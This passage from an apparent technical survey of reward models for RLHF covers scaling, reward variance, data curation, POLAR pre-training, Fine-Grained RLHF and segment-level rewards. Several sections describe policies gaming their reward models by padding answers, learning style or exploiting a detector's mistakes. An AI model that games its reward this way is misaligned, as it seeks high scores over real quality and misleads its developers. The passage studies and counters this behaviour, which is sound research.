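| 7B, training a 7B policy | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
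| 7B, training a 7B policy | All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B, training an 8B policy | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B, training an 8B policy | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

The run of 350 steps already had the KL penalty, so the extension to 950 came from the other two techniques. Switching to a sequence-level loss improved all three measures. Reward shaping is harder to judge. It allowed 400 more steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and AIME25 by 2.0. Reward shaping kept the run from collapsing, but the policy seems to have learned style during part of the extra training, which looks a lot like the padding problem again.

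With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the run without any of these techniques did as well as the run with all three, or slightly better. NVIDIA concludes that the scores of a large reward model are consistent enough to use as they are. But the policy was also different. It was an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 70 on ArenaHard before RLHF, and a stronger policy may have been harder to destabilise. A fair test would run the same ablation with both reward models on the same policy.

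### A generative reward model with 235 billion parameters

For the successor to these models, NVIDIA used a larger reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model built on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. The reward model writes a judgement of two responses, ending with a helpfulness score for each and a ranking.

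Judging responses in pairs takes a lot of compute. The policy produced 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model compared every pair, for 120 comparisons per prompt. With 128 prompts per step, the reward model had to write 15,360 judgements per step, where a scalar reward model would have needed only 2,048 scores. The RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps.

The bigger reward model still needed safeguards. Yang and colleagues adjusted the rewards for length and added a bonus for concise responses of sufficient quality, because the policy's token use otherwise grew quickly. To protect abilities the policy had learned in earlier stages, they also set the KL coefficient to 0.03, 30 times the value that had helped stabilise the small reward model.

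In the original Nemotron-Cascade models, RLHF lowered scores on a test of strict instruction following, and NVIDIA suggested that a large generative reward model could fix this. In the newer models, RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following. This improvement can't be attributed to the reward model's size alone, because the policy and the order of the training stages also changed, and the team did not try a smaller reward model.

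### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Larger reward models are usually more accurate, but accuracy only concerns the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that the distance between the scores matters as well, and specifically the distance between responses that the policy is likely to produce. They measure it with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy:

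$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

To see why this affects learning, take a policy that has a separate adjustable number for each possible response and turns these numbers into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If the likely responses all score close to the average, the second factor is tiny for them. For unlikely responses the first factor is tiny. Either way there is almost no gradient.

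Suppose there are three responses. The good one has a gold reward of 1, the mediocre one 0 and the terrible one −1. The policy gives them with probabilities of 29%, 70% and 1%. One reward model ranks all three correctly but spends nearly its whole range on the terrible response. The other confuses the mediocre response with the terrible one, so it gets only two of the three pairs right:

| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
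|---|---|---|
| Scores (good, mediocre, terrible) | 1, 0.9, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Pairs in the correct order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Policy's average reward | 0.91 | −0.41 |
| Reward variance | 0.039 | 0.82 |
| Gradient for the good response | 0.29 × 0.09 = 0.026 | 0.29 × 1.41 = 0.41 |
| Probability of the good response after one step | 29.7% | 48.0% |

The step adds the gradient to each number once, so the learning rate is 1. Both reward models use the full range from −1 to 1, so rescaling the scores wouldn't remove the difference. The less accurate model is wrong about a response that the policy rarely gives, but it clearly separates the two common ones. With best-of-n, the accurate model could never do worse, because that method uses only the order of the scores.

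Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the expected proxy or gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. This bound holds for ordinary language models. For the simplified kind of policy in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy.

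For the experiments, they took a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard and trained five proxies for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts came with responses from the policy itself. A sixth reward model was artificial. It kept the gold model's ranking but pushed the scores closer together. After putting all the scores on the same scale, they measured:

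| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

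They then trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The reward model with compressed scores raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than the gold model did. Across the reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, 0.94 with a simple average of variance and accuracy, and −0.40 with accuracy alone. The last correlation is negative partly because the set included a perfectly accurate model that they had designed to be slow.

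This advantage did not last, because with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. Training with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. In a second set of experiments with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's score the most for every policy, but the model was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise correspondingly. The best reward model depended on the policy.

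GRPO complicates this because it usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In the example above, this would stretch a gap of 0.1 between two responses to the same size as a gap of 2. Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO and maintain that their conclusions apply to it. One reason to expect this is that a real reward model's scores contain errors, and stretching tiny true gaps also stretches those errors.

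Neither NVIDIA nor Razin's group tested whether larger reward models have low variance. The smallest reward model in NVIDIA's runs seems to have had the opposite problem, since the policy raised its score easily and for the wrong reasons. The table does show a practical way to increase variance without adding parameters. Training on the policy's own responses doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those responses by 7 points. Keeping a quarter of the prompts with other models' responses preserved almost all of both gains and avoided most of the loss in accuracy elsewhere.

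### Curated data against more parameters

Improving the labels may be a cheaper way to make a reward model more accurate than increasing its size. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million after checking them, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

They checked the labels in two stages. In the first, annotators verified labels under a strict protocol that included looking up facts and having code run. The team then trained a reward model, found pairs on which it failed, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labelled these, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the team moved to an automatic second stage, which used two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs,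 to decide which of the remaining labels to trust. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each.

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model. After curation, scores rose steadily with more data, and about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, a 70-billion-parameter model. This qualifies the law that Aouad and colleagues fitted to synthetic comparisons, since the errors in real preference data evidently don't average out as their artificial label noise did.

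Human annotation accounted for much of the gain, but only when the annotators had help. In a controlled comparison, their labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed, and by 3.2 points when they used the full protocol and outside tools. In a similar test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

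The results for different sizes make it possible to compare the two routes. RM-Bench is especially relevant because its hard setting tests for the weakness that showed up in NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter run:

| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, style favors the better response | RM-Bench, style favors the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (earlier data) | 73.8 | 92.1 | 54.0 |
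| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 92.1 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 97.0 | 86.5 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on curated data beat the 70-billion-parameter model on average, but scored lower on RewardBench (90.3 against 95.1) and RewardBench 2 (68.3 against 76.5). On the hard setting of RM-Bench, the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest model trained on curated data, so size alone does little to prevent style bias. But when the data was held fixed, larger models were less biased by style, as NVIDIA also found. The starting model matters at least as much as size. The two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same data, yet their average scores differed by 6.5 points,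 more than the Qwen3 series gained between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies against four of the reward models. The figures are averages over four benchmarks of conversation and instruction following:

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 8B, earlier data | 31.6 | 45.9 |
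| 27B, earlier data | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| 4B, curated data | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| 8B, curated data | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The 4-billion-parameter model with curated data produced better policies than the older model nearly seven times its size. Within each generation of data, the larger reward model still produced better policies, by 2 to 3 points, though the models also came from different families. The training prompts came from the team's own preference data, which may have favored the new reward models somewhat, given NVIDIA's experience with unfamiliar prompts. The test included no 70-billion-parameter reward model, so it doesn't show whether the small curated models would also produce better policies than a model of that size.

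### A different pre-training objective

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has only learned to predict text. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, insert another stage of training, called POLAR, that needs no preference labels. They sample responses to the same prompt from many different language models. The reward model sees two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one model and a response $b$ from another, and learns to give the matching pair the higher score:

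$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

This teaches the reward model to notice how responses differ, but not which differences are good. Human annotators then rank three responses. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as more similar to it than the worst. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each response by its similarity to a reference answer, so every training prompt needs one. Ordinary reward models don't require reference answers.

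Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. With a POLAR reward model of 7 billion parameters, the policies scored 2 to 7 points higher than with WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback, a conventional reward model ten times as large. All four policies also scored higher with the 1.8-billion-parameter version of POLAR than with WorldPM.

The reference answers explain part of this. For one of the policies, which started at 56.5 and reached 60.5 with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the team added the ingredients one by one:

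| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

At both sizes, the pre-training contributed more than the references. It also contributed more than enlarging a conventional reward model from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on the references left the policy's average unchanged, so the policy couldn't have gained as much by imitating them directly.

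NVIDIA got worse results from a different kind of extra pre-training. WorldPM is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model further trained on 15 million preference pairs. NVIDIA's reward model learned faster at first when it started from WorldPM, but it finished at 94.1% on RewardBench, compared with 95.2% when it started from the ordinary chat model of the same size.

POLAR still benefits from size, and Dou and colleagues fitted a law to five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. With $N$ parameters, the loss on held-out pre-training data was close to

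$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

The fit is very good ($R^2 = 0.989$), but the exponent is small. Ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by about 9%, and halving the loss would take roughly 12 million times as many. The loss measures how well the reward model tells language models apart, which is only indirectly related to the quality of a policy trained on its scores. The 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter versions predicted human preferences about equally well, but the results of policies trained with them differed by about 0.6 points for two policies, 1.9 for another and 3.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

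## Separate human labels for each kind of error: Fine-Grained RLHF

The reward models described so far usually give each response a single score. PPO applies that score at the last token, with no indication of which sentences raised or lowered it. If an answer has nine good sentences and one false one, a high score makes the false sentence more likely along with the rest, and only averaging over many answers can distinguish it from the good ones. Comparing whole answers is also hard for annotators, who may disagree about whether a rambling answer is worse than one with a mistake.

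In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the errors in each response. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, changes both the density of the reward (how often the policy receives one within a response) and its type (which aspect of quality it measures). A developer could make either change alone, using a single toxicity model to score every sentence or three specialised models that each score a whole response. Glaese and colleagues (2022) had already trained separate reward models for different attributes, but they combined the scores into one reward per response.

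### The combined reward

Suppose there are $K$ reward models, one for each kind of error. Reward model $k$ divides the response $y$ into $L_k$ segments, which may be clauses, sentences or the whole text, and gives segment $j$ the score $R_k(x,y,j)$. The reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

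Here $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The weight $w_k$ sets how much each kind of error counts. The usual KL penalty also applies to every token.

In their question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues used three reward models. The relevance model gives each clause +1 or −1, the factuality model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model gives the whole response a number with no fixed range. The weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. One of their test questions was "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Take an invented answer with three sentences:

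| Segment that ends here | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Borden was prime minister at the start of 1920, | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| having once worked as a schoolteacher. | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.20 |
| Arthur Meighen succeeded him that year. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 |
| Meighen then held office without a break until 1926. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

Borden's earlier job is true but irrelevant. The last sentence is false, because Meighen lost office in 1921 and returned only briefly in 1926. The answer also omits that the change happened in July, which a reader needs in order to know who governed when. We assume the completeness model scores this omission at −0.4, which becomes −0.12 after weighting.

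The rewards add up to 0.98 before the KL penalty. A whole-response reward model could return the same 0.98 at the last token, but the policy would receive a positive reward right after the false sentence. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value used in this experiment, the KL penalty for a token that is 10% more probable than under the reference policy is $0.3 \times \ln 1.1 \approx 0.03$.

The placement matters because of how PPO assigns credit. It estimates each token's advantage, which measures how much better the response went from that point than a separate value model had predicted:

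$$A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ discount what happens later. If $\gamma$ is 1, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later enters the sum with weight $\lambda^{100}$, which is 0.37 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and 0.006 for $\lambda = 0.95$. In both experiments, Wu and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda = 0.99$ for whole-response rewards and $\lambda = 0.95$ for fine-grained ones. When rewards arrive often, PPO can discount distant ones heavily, so each reward mostly affects the words just before it. The value model can also carry information back to earlier tokens, but only after it learns which partial answers tend to end well.

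### Density alone: making GPT-2 less toxic

The first experiment had only one kind of error, toxicity, so it tested reward density by itself. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence-level prompts from the web that tend to make GPT-2 produce offensive text. The policy, GPT-2 large, generated continuations of at most 48 tokens. Wu and colleagues used Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, as the reward model. It gives a text a score $P$ from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

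The whole-response reward was $1 - P(y)$ at the last token, where $P$ is Perspective's toxicity score. For the dense reward, Fine-Grained RLHF queried Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the drop in toxicity, $P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$. If the second sentence raises the score from 0.05 to 0.60, it receives a reward of −0.55.

This design makes for an unusually clean comparison. When the sentence rewards are added up, all the intermediate scores cancel:

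$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)\big] = P(\text{empty text}) - P(y)$$

The total differs from the whole-response reward only by a constant, so both versions rank complete responses identically. The dense version just gives the reward earlier.

Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged these scores over the test prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. GeDi and DExperts steer the output during generation without training the policy by reinforcement learning.

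| System | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| RLHF, whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| RLHF, sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the whole-response reward, and hardly affected fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, aiming for similar perplexity, so the sentence-reward run had a weaker KL penalty (0.1 versus 0.3). A weaker penalty usually lowers toxicity but makes text less fluent. The sentence-reward run did better on both toxicity and fluency, so the penalty alone can't explain its advantage.

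However, Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score, so the experiment couldn't detect a policy that had learned to exploit Perspective's mistakes. It does show that training with dense rewards optimises the proxy reward more efficiently, but dense rewards require one query per sentence instead of one per response.

### Marking errors in long answers

The second experiment changed density and type together. Wu and colleagues built a dataset, QA-Feedback, from ASQA, which contains ambiguous factual questions with long answers. They supplied the relevant Wikipedia passages with each question, so the policy had to read and summarise them rather than recall facts. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

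They fine-tuned T5-large on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. The resulting model then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and annotators marked the errors in one answer to each, 3,353 answers in all. There were three categories:

| Category | Segment | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Clause, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
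| Facts that the passages contradict or don't support | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% |

Fine-Grained RLHF based its segment sizes on where annotators agreed. Two annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a clause or sentence contained an error. To avoid counting one fault twice, annotators checked facts only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant or repetitive. They also rewrote each answer to fix its errors.

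Fine-grained labels cost the same as preference labels. To produce the preference labels, the same 15 annotators compared four answers to each question in six pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, so the 3,353 marked answers cost roughly $5,500. ASQA reported that writing one answer by hand took about 15 minutes. The equal cost depends on the preference task covering four answers, since comparing only two would presumably be quicker.

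All the reward models started from Longformer-base, a small model that processes long texts but doesn't generate any. The relevance model was trained on 7,379 clauses with an error and 8,059 without, and the factuality model on 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without. Both predict whether a segment contains an error. The policy receives only this yes-or-no prediction, so a doubtful error lowers the reward as much as an obvious one.

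Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 6,821 pairs of answers. They built these pairs without having people compare the answers directly, by checking how much of the passage material in an annotator's corrected answer each sampled answer covered. They trained the whole-response baseline with the same loss on 14,981 human preference pairs.

### Results against preference training

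Wu and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on the three fine-grained rewards and, separately, on the preference reward. They compared both policies with the supervised starting model and with a T5-large fine-tuned on human answers to all 3,853 training questions. They didn't run a direct-optimisation baseline, and DPO itself came out only that year. The automatic scores on the test questions were:

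| System | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Supervised, all answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The first three measures came from the fine-grained run's own reward models, which gave that run an advantage on them. On ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written answer, the two RLHF policies were nearly equal. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which reused QA-Feedback with T5 policies of three sizes, avoided this kind of advantage in evaluation by scoring its policies with three separate reward models.

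The human evaluation on 200 test questions is therefore stronger evidence. Annotators found fewer factual errors in the fine-grained policy's answers than in any other system's. Preference RLHF also reduced factual errors, but it produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than its starting model. Fine-Grained RLHF avoided that increase, though it improved little on the starting model's rate of irrelevant and repetitive text.

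Annotators also compared answers side by side:

| Fine-Grained RLHF compared with | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 answers (completeness) | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Supervised, all answers (completeness) | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Preference RLHF (completeness) | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Preference RLHF (overall quality) | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The last row comes closest to testing whether people prefer the results, but its evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to 61 wins and 49 losses. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The advantage in completeness over Preference RLHF, 39 wins to 19, is much less likely to be due to chance. Fine-grained training clearly reduced the errors that annotators had learned to mark, but it's uncertain how much better readers would find the answers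 overall.

The preference baseline was also weak. Its reward model agreed with held-out human choices only 57.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs, and the relevance and factuality models classified 69.6% and 77.8% of segments correctly. Wu and colleagues take the gap between 57.2% and 70.9% as confirmation that overall quality is harder to judge than a specific fault, which is plausible, since annotators agreed more on each kind of error than on preferences. But the two accuracies measure different tasks, because the completeness pairs came from a consistent overlap rule, which is easier to learn than human choices.

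The experiment also cannot show which change helped, because the fine-grained policy was trained with denser rewards, separate types of reward, different labels and more accurate reward models all at once. A run that gave the sum of the same three scores at the last token would have isolated the effect of density, as the toxicity experiment did.

### Different weights, different answers

With several reward models, a developer can change the policy's behavior by changing the weights. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for factuality and completeness fixed and trained three policies with different weights for relevance:

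| Relevance weight | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |

The policies were asked when the French joined the American Revolution. The answer from the policy with the highest relevance weight covered only the secret shipments of 1775, the alliance of 1778 and the Spanish and Dutch help that followed. The answer at a weight of 0.3 added Britain's declaration of war, and the answer at 0.2 also named the two treaties that had provoked it. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers and found the same general pattern in 24.

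The reward formula suggests a likely reason. Suppose the policy copies a true but irrelevant one-clause sentence from a passage, and the factuality model accepts it. The sentence earns 0.5 for factuality minus the relevance weight, for a net reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 in the three runs. Before the KL penalty, padding therefore raises the reward in every run, and raises it more when the relevance weight is lower. The factuality model may also be unreliable on such sentences, which Wu and colleagues left out of its training data because annotators hadn't checked facts in irrelevant text.

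Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects, measured here on the development questions:

| Reward models used | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
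| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

The policy trained without the relevance model copied long stretches of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship Costa Concordia, it recounted the whole salvage operation and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. The policy trained without the factuality model answered directly that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion, but the passage gives that figure as the cost of the entire disaster, including compensation to victims. As measured by the factuality model, this policy's answers contained more factual errors than the supervised starting model's.

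### Competing rewards, hand-set weights and fixed categories

The relevance and completeness rewards pull the policy in opposite directions. During training, the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward did the reverse, until they reached a balance. Some conflict is unavoidable, because a more detailed answer is more likely to include something the reader didn't need. The weights determine where the balance falls, and Wu and colleagues chose them by hand. They fixed the factuality weight at 0.5, tried values between 0 and 0.5 for the others, and kept a combination that let all three rewards rise. That is a sensible engineering rule, but it doesn't show how much irrelevant text people would accept to avoid missing a fact. Preference labels contain some information about that trade-off that error labels leave out.

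The relevance model's mistakes show how subjective the categories can be. Wu and colleagues examined 20 clauses on which it disagreed with the annotators, and all 20 contained background information that was neither a direct answer nor clearly off-topic. The factuality model often misjudged sentences that paraphrased the passages heavily, which could well make a policy trained with it less likely to paraphrase.

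The categories also reflect what counts as a good answer in one task. The annotation instructions called for background information as well as the direct answer, because the ASQA questions are ambiguous. When asked when the Rams football team went to St. Louis, ChatGPT gave the year 1995 in a single sentence. The fine-grained policy's answer began with the team's founding in Cleveland in 1936 and reached St. Louis in its fourth sentence. By the dataset's standard, ChatGPT's answers lacked necessary background, and they scored only 40.92 on ROUGE. Many users would still prefer its short answer about the Rams. Someone training a policy to write code or console a friend would need new categories, segment sizes and annotation instructions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes considerable manual work.

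The models were small by present standards. Both policies had fewer than a billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the smallest policy in NVIDIA's runs, and their reward models were smaller still. A modern policy makes fewer obvious errors, and a modern reward model might learn more from preference labels than Longformer did, so the advantage of marking errors could shrink. Wu and colleagues left open the effect of reward model size. Their factuality labels also relied on passages that contained the answer, which a chatbot's users rarely supply.

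The study introduced fine-grained rewards in the sense used here, and two lines of work followed from it. One learns dense rewards from preferences between whole responses, without marked errors. The other replaces the fixed categories with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that can differ from prompt to prompt.

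## Rewards for segments and tokens learned from whole-response preferences

Public datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of ordinary preference pairs, so several research groups have tried to learn dense rewards from those instead of from marked errors. The reward model gives every part of a response its own score $r_j$, a rule $f$ combines the scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the combined scores of the chosen and rejected responses:

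$$e(x,y) = f(r_1,\dots,r_n), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(e(x,y_c) - e(x,y_r)\big)$$

The reward model has to infer which parts of a response are good or bad from patterns across many preference pairs, such as a kind of phrase that keeps appearing in rejected responses.

### Many divisions fit the same label

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the rule simply adds up the sentence scores. Here are three ways to divide the same totals:

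| Division | "The capital is Canberra." | "It lies inland." | Total (chosen) | "The capital is Sydney." | "It lies on the coast." | Total (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the fact | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Credit at the end | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Credit reversed | −2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |

The loss is 0.37 in every row, so the preference label gives no reason to choose the first. More data doesn't fully solve this. A reward model reads everything up to the sentence it is scoring, so it can move credit between neighbouring sentences by an amount $\Phi$ that depends on the text so far:

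$$r'_j = r_j + \Phi(y_{\le j}) - \Phi(y_{\le j-1})$$

When the scores are summed, every $\Phi$ term cancels except the first and the last. If $\Phi$ is zero for complete responses, only its value for the prompt alone remains. This value is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the loss.

These shifts would be harmless with a perfect value model, which would account for them and leave PPO's advantages unchanged. But real value models are imperfect and PPO discounts distant rewards, so a policy trained on the third row could well learn to open with Sydney. The architecture or an added loss therefore has to divide the reward sensibly. The labels contain no information about the individual parts, so if this kind of dense reward helps, it does so by making the same preferences easier to learn from.

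### Segments that begin where the text is hard to predict

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a token is too small a unit to judge, since many tokens are only fragments of words. They split each response into segments, starting a new one wherever the entropy of the supervised fine-tuned model's next-token distribution exceeds a cutoff, because the remaining tokens of a phrase are usually easy to predict once it has begun. Their usual cutoff of 1.75, if measured in nats, is about the entropy of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

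The reward model averages the segment scores inside the Bradley-Terry loss. For PPO, Yin and colleagues then normalise each score by its position. Opening segments are often greetings or other filler, so a typical score at the start of a response differs from one near the end. If $p$ is the fraction of the response's segments completed so far, they fit

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

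to the scores of 60,000 sampled data points, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Finally, they split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens, so a reward of 0.6 on a three-token segment becomes 0.2 per token.

They trained the reward models on about 700,000 public preference pairs and the policies on prompts from UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. The comparisons are fairly clean, because a very high cutoff turns the same program into a whole-response reward model and a cutoff of zero turns it into a token-level one. The table gives win rates on ArenaHard and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and a length-controlled score:

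| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini (3.8B): AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Characters per answer | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 | 25.1 | 1,473 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 1,221 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 2,164 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 2,218 |
| Text between punctuation marks | 25.6 | 32.8 | 2,626 | | | |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 1,940 | 23.8 | 26.0 | 1,744 |
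| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 | 25.1 | 30.4 | 2,264 |

Segment rewards did best on both models and produced answers only slightly longer than whole-response training did. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, Phi-3-mini rose from 81.6% to 86.7% with segment rewards but fell to 77.8% with a whole-response reward. Token rewards did about as well as segment rewards (87.3%), so on this test, rewarding parts of the response mattered more than whether those parts were segments or tokens.

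One further run isolates the effect of reward density, which the question-answering experiment with marked errors could not. When Yin and colleagues gave the average of the segment scores as a single reward at the end, Phi-3-mini reached 27.2 on AlpacaEval, about the same as with an ordinary reward model, so nearly all of the gain came from delivering the reward earlier. They also took segment rewards from an ordinary whole-response reward model. The resulting policy scored 14.4, worse than before training, and its answers were less than half as long as the starting model's. Evidently, an ordinary reward model's scores for unfinished text can't be used without modification.

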